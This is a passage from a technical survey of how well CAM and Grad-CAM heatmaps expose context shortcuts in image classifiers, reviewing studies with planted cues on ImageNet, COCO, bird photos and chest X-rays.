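Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network of this type whose scores cannot depend on the bottom of the image. They cut the connections from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of its last grid to the layers that compute the scores, and trained it on ImageNet. The remaining 5 rows lie over the top 80 pixels of the image, but their receptive fields extend down to pixel 170. Cutting off 64% of the grid therefore excluded only the bottom 54 pixels, or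 24% of the image.

Even HiResCAM can miss a shortcut in this network, although it correctly calculates what each position contributes to the score. Its map is always dark below pixel 88, because the positions there have no connection to the score. A table between pixels 88 and 170 could still raise the score for "fork" through the rows above it. The map would then show the table's contribution higher up, perhaps over the fork.

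Grad-CAM produced false alarms in the same network. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested it on 200 pictures that each showed two animals of the same kind, one of them mostly in the invisible strip. They measured how much of the map fell in the strip by the ratio

$$\mu=\frac{\lVert\text{map in the strip}\rVert_2}{\lVert\text{whole map}\rVert_2},$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared values. The ratio averaged 0.23 for pictures assembled from two photographs and 0.22 for computer-generated ones. A map with the same value everywhere would score 0.49, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part, but the correct ratio is zero. The cause is that Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions, so networks that pool their last grid don't have this problem.

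In transformers, information travels between tokens through self-attention, which updates each token by adding a weighted average of information from all tokens. In simplified form, the new token for patch $i$ is

$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vh_j,\qquad \sum_j a_{ij}=1,$$

where $V$ is a matrix learned in training and $a_{ij}$ is the weight of patch $j$ in the update of patch $i$. The network computes these weights from the content of the tokens, and a distant patch can get as much weight as a neighbouring one. If the fork's token has a weight of 0.3 in the update of a table token, a good part of what the table token takes in comes from the fork. After several such layers, the map for "fork" may be bright over the table because of the fork, which is a false alarm. Information can also flow the other way, so that evidence from the table ends up over the fork and the viewer misses a shortcut.

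Nearly uniform patches of an image can be especially misleading. According to *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), they can carry information about the class of the whole image instead of their own content. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute this to attention that spans the whole image and to labels that describe the image only as a whole. Together, these let a network use irrelevant background patches to represent the entire scene. A common remedy is to add extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and can hold this information, though they may not be enough in larger models. In a network with this problem, deleting the token for a patch of sky could change the prediction even if repainting the sky would not.

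### Hiding the object and hiding the background

Karjauv measured how much evidence in the background comes from the object. He used ImageNet's validation images, for which annotators have drawn boxes around the target objects. He ran each image through his five classifiers three times: unchanged, with the area inside the boxes covered, and with the area outside them covered. He counted a grid position as part of the object if any of its pixels fell inside a box.

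| Network | Images with the class in the background, object visible | Same, object hidden | Object positions with the correct class, background visible | Same, background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% | 77.3% | 77.1% |

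The first three networks are convolutional, Swin is a transformer, and MaxViT combines convolution with attention. For Swin and MaxViT, most of the apparent evidence from the context disappeared when the object was hidden. In one photograph of a warthog, the background positions were assigned arbitrary classes once the animal was hidden.

False alarms of this kind are not limited to transformers. Karjauv connects the large drops to attention and notes that convolutional networks lost less, which is true in percentage points. But the convolutional EfficientNet lost 56% of its cases, almost as large a share as the transformers Swin (60%) and MaxViT (58%). ResNet-50, also convolutional, lost only 17%.

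The last two columns test for the opposite error, missing a shortcut. If the positions on the object had depended heavily on the background, hiding the background should have made fewer of them correct, but the figures changed by less than two percentage points. This is reassuring, at least on average over ImageNet. However, the test records only which class scores highest at each position. If a table raises the local score for "fork" from 6 to 9 and no other class exceeds 5, hiding the table does not change the result.

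Context mattered more in a similar test on COCO. Karjauv took ten pretrained networks and trained only a new final layer for each, using one randomly chosen object in each photograph as the label. With the object visible, at least one background position received its class in 76% to 93% of images, depending on the network. With the object covered, the range was still 53% to 84%. The labels probably encouraged this, because a photograph of a fork and a table would often be labeled "fork", making the table good evidence for forks. The figures could also have been raised by the way Karjauv covered the objects, which left their outlines visible, and by the size of some networks' grids, since with up to 256 positions at least one is more likely to match.

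For some ImageNet classes, too, the background still provides evidence for the class when the object is hidden. Swin classified at least one background position as "basketball" in every picture of a basketball, and in 96% of them after Karjauv covered the ball. The figures were the same for "bearskin", a tall fur hat worn by ceremonial guards, and MaxViT reached 98% for both classes. After looking at the pictures, Karjauv suggests that the cues are the players and the court for "basketball" and military uniforms for "bearskin". A highlighted basketball court therefore probably reflects a shortcut rather than a side effect of attention.

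These classes are extreme cases that Karjauv selected, and his measure requires only one matching position, so the results don't show that the network would still label the whole picture "basketball". The class "web site" stayed at 100% in all five networks, but its pictures are mostly screenshots, so the area outside the covered box probably showed more of the same page.

### When the mask creates the evidence

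Covering the object can also make its class appear in the background. For ResNet-50, the share of images with the correct class in the background rose from 33% to 72% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 0% to 20% for the soup bowl. These increases probably exaggerate the effect, because they are among the largest of 1,000 classes and each is based on at most 50 images. Karjauv suggests that foliage or tableware may be cues that have little influence while the object is visible.

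A closer look at one photograph of a garden spider points to a different explanation. Originally, ResNet-50 labeled the position over the spider "garden spider" and positions over the web "spider web". When Karjauv covered the spider, some web positions changed to "garden spider". This looked like a context shortcut, with the network using the web as a sign of the spider.

Karjauv then had an image generator remove the spider and fill the gap with web. The classifier again labelled the web positions "spider web". When he put the mask on this spiderless picture, some of those labels changed to "garden spider", and masks of other colours had the same effect. The mask must therefore have contributed to the "garden spider" predictions. The receptive fields of neighbouring positions include the edge of the mask, which is unlike anything in the training images, but Karjauv doesn't know why this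 would produce the hidden animal's class.

This is a single photograph, but it shows that hiding an object can itself cause a false alarm. Some of the 28.7% that remained for ResNet-50 may have come from the masks instead of context. The drop from 34.5% may also be small because an increase caused by the masks partly offset a larger decrease from losing the object's evidence. Karjauv treats the local predictions as diagnostic evidence, not as reliable labels for each part of an image.

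### Cues that have no place of their own

Many cues affect a whole image, including the reversed brightness in some of the Mount Sinai X-rays, a slight blur, a colour cast, and the traces that cameras and compression software leave in photographs. A classifier can use such a cue whenever it is more common in one class than in others.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Invisible Shortcuts* using JPEG compression, which shrinks photo files. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They then made several versions of the training set, varying the probability that an image was recompressed with its class's setting rather than a random one, and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. As that probability rose, the barely visible traces of compression made predictions from the network's features more accurate on test images compressed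 by the same scheme. When the probability was high, they also made predictions less accurate on the original test images.

Such correlations also arise by accident. In a large collection of captioned web images, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Compression settings also correlate weakly with ImageNet's labels, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation is 0.067 in a larger version of ImageNet, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive to image processing and camera traces. The two versions of ImageNet differ in other ways too, so the experiments with assigned settings are better evidence of the cause.

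The arithmetic of a CAM explains how such a shortcut can stay hidden. Suppose that on a 7 by 7 grid the fork contributes 10 points at each of two positions, and a compression trace contributes 0.5 points at every position. The trace supplies 24.5 of the 44.5 points, more than the fork. But the usual rescaling to values between 0 and 1 removes the trace from the map:

$$\frac{0.5-0.5}{10.5-0.5}=0,\qquad \frac{10.5-0.5}{10.5-0.5}=1.$$

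The two fork positions end up at 1 and all the others at 0, as they would without the trace. The map highlights only the fork, so the viewer misses a shortcut that supplies more than half of the score.

Such traces may not be equally strong everywhere. Blur, for example, changes sharp edges more than it changes an evenly lit wall, so a unit that responds to blur may respond most strongly along the outline of the fork. The map would then highlight the right object even though the classifier was relying on blur. If the trace is strongest over a cloudy sky instead, the viewer might wrongly blame the sky and miss the actual shortcut.

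### Small objects on a coarse grid

An object with a specific location in the image can still merge with its surroundings, because the maps in a network's deeper layers can be about a thousandth the size of the image, as *CAMERAS* (2021) points out.

Suppose that only one position of a 7 by 7 grid has a value above zero, and that a 20-by-20-pixel fork lies in the middle of its 32-pixel block. The usual way of enlarging a map makes the value fade gradually towards the centres of the neighbouring blocks. With a threshold of 20% of the maximum, the highlighted region is about 51 pixels across at its widest and covers almost 2,000 pixels, of which the fork fills at most 400. A program that counts objects would find mostly table under the highlighted region and wrongly report a shortcut, even if the network had responded only to the fork. If the network had instead responded to a pattern on the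 tabletop next to the fork, the map would look the same, and someone who expected it to highlight the fork would miss the shortcut.

### Whether the map depends on what the network learned

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the classifier. An edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline a fork in any photograph without being trained. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some popular heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector. They developed two tests of whether a method's maps depend on what the network has learned.

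One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the new maps with the original map. If the maps hardly change, they can't be explaining anything the network learned. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network performs no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

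Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that discards negative gradients at each layer, failed the test with random weights because its maps barely changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed that test. Maps that don't depend on the learned weights may highlight a table the classifier doesn't use or leave out one that it does.

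Grad-CAM's result was less clear on one measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. On ImageNet, SSIM stayed about as high for Grad-CAM as for the two methods that failed, probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth. Small patches of two smooth maps can be similar even when the bright areas are in different places.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed Grad-CAM in a simple network with random weights. The network has one layer of more than 20 filters, followed by a final layer with no connection to the lower half of each filter's output. They proved that the expected value of the map is positive wherever the image is not black, even in the lower half, which cannot affect the prediction. A Grad-CAM map can therefore highlight bright parts of an image before the network is trained.

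In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticise these tests, arguing that the results depend on the images used. If an image shows a single digit on an empty background, a random network and a trained one may both respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to. Similar maps would then be correct and would not show a fault in the method.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore made pictures with more than one possible cue. In one experiment, each picture combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a fixed group of five classes. Maps from guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network, but only the espresso for a network trained on the task. Guided backpropagation had failed the original test but passed this one, as did plain gradients. They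 did not test Grad-CAM, but they conclude that the tests may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the tests reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a constant. If both maps consist of unrelated random noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is small. The test then records a large change and gives the method a good score, although neither map contains any information. Noisy gradient maps have this advantage over smoother ones.

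Binder and colleagues also object that a network with random upper layers keeps much of its original behaviour. Its lower layers are still trained, and whatever produces strong responses in them is likely to affect the output strongly even when the upper weights are random. They tested this on VGG16, leaving the layers up to the twelfth unchanged and randomising the rest. Their maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, still highlighted many of the same details and left the surface of a lake and the grass dark. They conclude that a faithful map should keep some of its structure in this test. In their view, the test can show that a method responds to the weights, but a larger change in the map does not make one method better than another.

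Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. The maps from every method they tested, including Grad-CAM, changed at least somewhat, so every method passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no. But all of them scored poorly in absolute terms, and their ranking differed strongly between the original test and the version that randomises the whole network. In some settings, Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a map of random values.

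*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a recent overview of explanation methods, describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM, for example, passes them yet highlights a strip of the image that a network cannot use. The tests also provide little evidence about context in particular. Randomizing the weights erases what a network has learned about both forks and tables, so a map that changes could have depended on either.

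None of these tests covers deliberate deception, which can cause either error. Heo, Joo and Moon showed in 2019 that further training can make a network's heatmaps misleading while barely changing its predictions.

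## Tests on classifiers with a shortcut planted on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which cues an ordinary classifier uses, so its heatmaps cannot be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create one by planting a shortcut, an artificial cue added to the training images of one class. After checking that the classifier relies on the cue, they score whether its heatmaps highlight it.

### Making sure that the classifier uses the cue

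Suppose every automobile in the training images has a white square on it. If the trained classifier recognises new automobiles only when they have the square, it relies on the square, and a correct map should highlight that square. The test also needs a second classifier, trained on the same images without squares. If this classifier's maps also highlight the square on images with the square, the mapping method may favour bright patches.

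Adding a cue does not guarantee that the classifier will use it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined a 2020 test in which Adebayo and others paired dogs and birds with fixed backgrounds. Adebayo's team expected correct maps to highlight only the background. But a classifier trained on the same images was highly accurate on images showing only the animal, only the background, or both, so a map that highlighted the dog was not necessarily wrong.

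Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, add that a test should neither change the classifier nor give it images unlike its training images. They plant a backdoor, so that a trigger pattern in an image makes the classifier predict a class they chose. To score a heatmap, they take an image with the trigger and replace the pixels ranked highest in the heatmap with the same pixels from the clean original. If the heatmap highlights the trigger, this removes the trigger and restores the original prediction.

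The watermarked zebras of Hinns and Martens were also a planted shortcut, though they used pixel-level heatmaps. The tests below include CAM or Grad-CAM.

### A white marker on automobiles

Birchfield (2026) describes a small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook with working code. He trained a network to tell cats from automobiles on 300 tiny photographs of each. For a second network, he put a white 5-by-5-pixel marker in the top left corner of every automobile photograph in the training set.

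| Network | Accuracy, clean test images | Accuracy, marked test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with markers on automobiles | 63.0% | 98.0% |

In the marked test images, only the automobiles can have had the marker, because the second network would otherwise have labelled the cats "automobile" as well. If the test set contained equal numbers of cats and automobiles, an accuracy of 98% means that the network got at least 96% of the cats right. To score only 63% on clean images, it must then have recognised only 26% to 30% of the unmarked automobiles, so it clearly relied on the marker.

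Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the marker's 25 pixels. He compared Grad-CAM with a plain gradient map over the pixels.

| Network | Test images | Grad-CAM peak on the marker's place | Gradient peak on the marker's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers | marked | 100% | 96% |
| Trained with markers | clean | 92% | 56% |

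On marked images, Grad-CAM highlighted the marker every time for the network that relied on it and never for the other network. The second result rules out the explanation that the maps simply highlight any white square.

The last row is harder to interpret because there was no marker to highlight. Birchfield sees the 92% as a strength of Grad-CAM. He argues that the network's computation still depends on the corner, and that Grad-CAM detects this better than a noisy pixel map because it averages the gradients.

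The hits on clean images could also be an artifact of empty maps. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so if nothing in a clean image counts as evidence for the class, the whole map is zero. A program that looks for the maximum of such a map will usually return the first position it checks, the top left corner. The marker usually goes in that corner, so an empty map would count as a hit.

The 0% for the unaffected network doesn't rule this out. It comes from marked images, and a network that has learned what automobiles look like will find some evidence in most of them. Birchfield gives no figure for this network on clean images and doesn't count the empty maps.

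The gradient maps do suggest that some of the effect is real. They are rarely zero everywhere, and in 56% of clean images they peaked at the marker's location, an area covering only 2.4% of the picture. The affected network seems to have become sensitive to changes in that corner. It is unclear how much of Grad-CAM's 92% reflects this sensitivity. Repeating the experiment with the marker at the bottom right would separate the two explanations, since empty maps would still peak at the top left.

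### Sheep without their red square

A second experiment did put the cue at the bottom right. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, with a red square added to that corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no squares, and the network often labelled the sheep in them "cow". For one such sheep, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the animal, not the empty corner. A viewer might have concluded that the network had used the right part of the image but had trouble recognising the animal.

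A class activation map cannot show a missing cue, even when the cue's absence changes the prediction. Suppose the square adds 10 points to the score for "sheep" and the wool adds 1, while "cow" has a bias of 3. "Sheep" wins by 11 to 3 when the square is present, but "cow" wins by 3 to 1 when it is removed. The map for "sheep" then shows only the wool, which the usual rescaling raises to full brightness. The map for "cow" is empty because a bias has no position in the image.

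Bacha and George look for the cue in the training images instead. They first measure how similar a training image $z$ and the test image $z'$ are in their effect on the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S(z,z')=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z),\,\nabla_\theta L(z')\big),$$

where $L$ is the error on an image. If $S$ is high, adjusting the weights to fit the training image better would also reduce the error on the test image. They then compute how much $S$ would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, which gives a heatmap over that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the new heatmap highlighted the square.

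The comparison is a little unfair to Grad-CAM because it was applied only to a test image without the square. A Grad-CAM map of a training image with the square might have revealed the shortcut too. Mapping some training images as well as the errors is therefore useful when checking a real classifier, because the cue may be missing from the images the classifier gets wrong.

### Dogs in bamboo forests

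Context usually consists of ordinary things rather than artefacts such as white and red squares. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, came closer to the case of the fork and the table. They cut objects of ten kinds, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, out of COCO photographs and pasted them at random places into pictures of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. Every kind of object appeared in every kind of scene, with 1,000 images for each combination. The objects were a third to a half of the scene's size.

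One ResNet-50 learned to name the object in each picture, and another learned to name the scene. Each picture exists with and without its pasted object, so the object could be removed without leaving a hole. Removing it cut the object classifier's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, and raised the scene classifier's from 94.0% to 95.5%. A good map should therefore reflect that the object is essential to the object classifier but slightly hinders the scene classifier.

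Yang and Kim trained another ten scene classifiers with a real shortcut. For the first, they pasted a dog into every training image of a bamboo forest and into no other scene. For the second, they put dogs into two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten kinds. They tested how well each classifier recognised bamboo forests with and without the dog.

| Kinds of scene with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
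|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog (%) | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog (%) | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

The first classifier resembles the fork detector. It uses the dog, but it has also learned what bamboo looks like, so it still recognises most forests without a dog. Yang and Kim say that the loss generally shrinks as dogs become more common, but the figures look more like a sudden drop, from between 14 and 21 points when dogs appear in up to six kinds of scene to at most 2 points when they appear in more.

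Their main score compares two classifiers on the same images. If $G(f)$ is the average heatmap value over the pasted object for classifier $f$, the model contrast score is

$$\text{MCS}=G(f_1)-G(f_2),$$

where $f_1$ is the classifier for which the object matters more. Grad-CAM came second, just behind TCAV, a method that tests a network for a named concept and produces no heatmap. In the dog series, Grad-CAM's scores followed the loss of accuracy closely, again just behind TCAV. With only ten classifiers that fall into two groups, however, almost any measure that declines along the series would correlate fairly well. Guided backpropagation barely changed and kept outlining the dog whether or not it mattered.

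Two further measures count false alarms in the maps of a single classifier. The first is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less highlighting than the piece of scene it covers. It should get less when the classifier names scenes, because the object only hides part of the scene. Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best on this measure. For the second, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network gave almost the same class scores with the dog as without it, so the map should hardly change. Most of the other methods highlighted the dog much more strongly than the scene it covered in over 80% of images, while Grad-CAM and plain gradients did so less often.

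These are good results for Grad-CAM, but they have limits. The scores were designed to detect maps that highlight unimportant things, and they are less informative about maps that overlook important ones. Except for TCAV, the other methods tested were all based on gradients. A pasted dog also has sharp edges and the wrong lighting, and it seldom touches anything related to the label. Yang and Kim describe their test as easier than real images, and suggest that a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too.

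### Labels assigned by a coin toss

Zhou, Booth and colleagues argue that a classifier in such a test could ignore the object and rely entirely on the scene. This objection is weak for the first six classifiers in the dog series, since removing the dog reduced their accuracy. But it does apply to exactly how much of the heatmap the dog should get. If the classifier uses both dog and bamboo, no one can say whether the right share is half or nine tenths.

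Their own design removes the ambiguity by making everything except the planted cue useless. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species from Flickr and set up classification tasks with two species each. They relabeled each photograph by coin toss, so the bird no longer predicted the label, and then altered every photograph that had one of the two labels. A network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using the alteration.

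They used five alterations that could occur by accident when someone collects images: blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noisy pixels, and a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%, and the researchers scored the maps of those. The score is the share of the heatmap that falls in the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|},$$

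where $s_i$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $i$. It should be close to 100%. The region includes every place where a watermark could have been, even in images without one, because the network may use its absence as evidence for the other label.

None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. The best, a version of SHAP, averaged 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% a random map would score. SHAP estimates what each part of an image contributes by comparing the prediction with those for reference images. Grad-CAM did worse on average. The networks were ResNet-34s, which pool their last feature maps, so testing Grad-CAM on them also tested the original CAM.

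A CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of its shortfall, because highlighting that spills over the edge of the region lowers the score. Another part comes from images without the watermark, on which the methods often did worse than on images with it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues suspect that the network checks for the watermark and defaults to the other label when it is absent. The sheep without its red square showed the same problem, but this test used many more images.

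They also followed the networks through training. As accuracy rose, the networks must have relied more on the alteration, so its share of the heatmap should have grown. It clearly did for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or erratic for the other combinations of method and alteration. Someone comparing Grad-CAM maps from two stages of training could therefore easily miss that the network had come to rely more on the shortcut.

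In a last experiment, they made the bird predictive again, to varying degrees, by keeping the original label with probability $r$. Looking only at the bird could therefore give the right label at most a fraction $r$ of the time. To decide how much highlighting the alteration should get when both cues mattered, they used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. It averages what a cue adds on its own and what it adds when the classifier already has the other cue.

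Suppose the alteration alone allows perfect accuracy and the bird alone allows 80%, with 50% for guessing. The alteration adds 50 points on its own and 20 when the bird is already available, an average of 35. The bird adds 30 points on its own and none when the alteration is already available, an average of 15. The alteration should then get 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the heatmap. In general, for a perfect classifier, the alteration's share should be at least $1.5-r$, where $r$ is the accuracy the bird alone allows.

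Grad-CAM did not show the expected decline as the bird became more informative. SHAP did, but only for watermarks. The result matters for context shortcuts because the object and its surroundings usually both predict the label. However, the Shapley value is only one way to divide the credit, and a CAM divides up a class score rather than accuracy. Grad-CAM's failure shows that a cue's brightness doesn't measure how much the classifier gains from it, but not that the map misrepresents the score.

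### Tags and lines on chest X-rays

Medical images are a more realistic setting, because hospital tags and similar marks are known sources of shortcuts. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. The planted cue was a hospital tag at the lower left, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the bottom. They added it to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the X-rays of patients with the condition, in both the training and the test images. As the share rose, the networks' performance became nearly perfect, so networks that used the shortcut would have scored well in ordinary testing.

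To make sure that the cue mattered in each image they scored, they kept only images whose predicted label changed when they added or removed it. Their first score, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the cue's pixels $C$ that belong to the brightest 10% of the heatmap, $T$:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{|C\cap T|}{|C|}.$$

A random map would score about 0.1. A map loses no points for highlighting other areas, which is fair because the network may also use the heart. The score is biased against large cues, since even a perfect map scores only 0.5 when the cue covers 20% of the image.

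The second score is the correlation between the maps of the same X-ray with and without the cue. It should be low because the cue changed the prediction. A method that always highlights the lower left corner would do well on the first score but badly on the second.

Sun and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with four other methods on a ResNet-50, and also tested Attri-Net, a classifier designed to produce its own explanations. Attri-Net and SHAP came closest to the ideal on both scores, while the gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, did poorly. This agrees with what Adebayo and others reported in 2022 for X-rays of hands and knees. Guided backpropagation scored about the same on the first measure whether or not the network had learned the shortcut.

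SHAP did extremely well on tags but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that their version of SHAP hides whole blocks of the image, and one block can cover a small tag but not a set of long thin lines. A coarse map has a similar problem with thin lines. Coarseness does less to explain a poor score on the tag, because the score ignores any highlighting that extends beyond the tag.

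Grad-CAM ranked high in Yang and Kim's test and low in the X-ray test, but these results are compatible. Yang and Kim did not include SHAP, so a method could rank first in their test and still do worse than SHAP. Their cue was also a dog that took up a large part of the picture, and Grad-CAM's coarse grid is much better suited to a cue that size than to a tag. SHAP also has an advantage in the X-ray test because it hides parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, which is already close to testing directly whether the classifier relies on those parts.

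### Maps trained to stay on the object

Planted shortcuts would also be useful for checking networks whose training steers their maps towards the object. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, wanted Grad-CAM maps to concentrate on the object. During training, they gave the network boxes or outlines that showed where the object was. A small added layer, the gate, learned to assign a weight $M_u$ near 1 to positions inside the outline and near 0 to positions outside it. The network then classified the image from the weighted average of its feature maps,

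$$z=\frac{1}{U}\sum_u M_u H_u,$$

where $H_u$ is the list of responses at position $u$ and $U$ is the number of positions. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard score for locating the bird with Grad-CAM rose from 0.584 to 0.715, while accuracy stayed at about 75%.

Most of the gain came from changes in the feature maps themselves. When a network learned the gate but classified from the unweighted feature maps, the score still reached 0.683.

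A network with a better-placed map may still use the background. If a gated network were trained on cats photographed indoors and dogs photographed on grass, the gate would remove most of what the network computes at positions over the grass. But positions over the dog also respond to the pixels around it, so the network could use the grass through them while its map stayed on the dog. Draelos and Carin's proposed penalty for highlighting the wrong region might likewise move the highlighting without removing the shortcut. Planting a background and then swapping it would show whether the network still depends on it.

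### From markers to tables

In the test with bird photographs, Zhou, Booth and colleagues made their alterations more or less visible, for example by changing the size of the watermark's text. Only SHAP on watermarks improved consistently with visibility. This result does not support the idea that Birchfield's marker was easy to find because it was white and conspicuous.

The marker's position probably helped more. It sat in a corner, away from most of what makes an automobile recognisable, so highlighting there could hardly be due to anything else. A table lies under the fork, so a coarse map can hardly separate the two. A bright spot beside the fork is therefore much weaker evidence for a table shortcut than a bright corner for a marker shortcut.

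The marker was also on every automobile in the training images, and the network learned little else. Forks, by contrast, sometimes appear without tables, so training can lead a network to learn both objects. Its map may then highlight parts of both, and none of these tests provides a rule for estimating from such a map how much the network relies on the table.

Failures do not necessarily carry over either. Thin lines on an X-ray are harder to show on a coarse map than a table, which fills many grid positions. The pasted dog is more like a table in this respect, and Grad-CAM did well on it. But the dog had no natural connection with the bamboo around it, whereas forks and tables share edges, shadows and a typical arrangement.

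Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend that, before examining the real classifier, researchers train one that is certain to use a known cue and check that the chosen method finds it. In tests for context shortcuts, the planted cue should resemble the suspected one in size and position. Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on tables would learn more from one trained to depend on tables than from one trained to depend on a white square in the corner of the image. A good starting point would be the COCO training sets in which Plumb and colleagues controlled how often two real objects appear together, provided that accuracy on images without the second object confirms that the classifier uses it.

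## Whether people can find a shortcut they were not told about

Researchers who plant a shortcut know which part of a heatmap to check, but someone auditing a real classifier seldom does. For example, an engineer might not know that a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays relies on a hospital tag. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert such an engineer. They tested four kinds of heatmap, all based on gradients with respect to single pixels. They did not test CAM or Grad-CAM, so their results apply to class activation maps only indirectly.

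### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. In the hand X-rays, that class was children before puberty.

To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they took images without it that the network did not assign to the cue's class $c$. They then added the cue and measured how often the answer changed to $c$:

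$$\text{reliance score}=P\big(f(x_{\text{with cue}})=c\;\big|\;f(x)\neq c\big).$$

The study counted a network as relying on the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as unaffected if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. It does not cover networks between these limits, which might well include a classifier that recognises forks but also uses tables as a cue.

Three measures compare heatmaps by SSIM, the similarity index from the sanity checks:

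- The known-cue measure compares the map of a shortcut network, on an image with the cue, with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- The unknown-cue measure uses images without the cue and compares the maps of a shortcut network and an unaffected one. A high value is bad, because the shortcut network's maps then look normal.
- The false-alarm measure makes the same comparison on images with the cue. A high value is bad here too, because the unaffected network's maps then look as if it relied on the cue. A variant compares the unaffected network's map with the ideal one.

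Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the tag, plain gradient maps and guided backpropagation scored as follows:

| Measure | Hands, gradient | Hands, guided backpropagation | Dogs, gradient | Dogs, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
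| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| False alarm, compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

They conclude that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible cue that someone already suspects. Heatmaps failed to do even this for the blurred background, where no method scored above 0.35 on the known-cue measure.

The dog results show how serious false alarms can be. With plain gradients, the unaffected network's maps were slightly closer to the ideal shortcut map (0.76) than those of the network that relied on the tag (0.71). Someone who suspected the tag and saw it highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

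The unknown-cue results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a tag that nobody suspects. But every method except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two networks' maps did differ. This difference may not help an auditor, who has no unaffected network for comparison. The tag may also explain little of the difference, since training the same network from different random starting weights can also change its maps.

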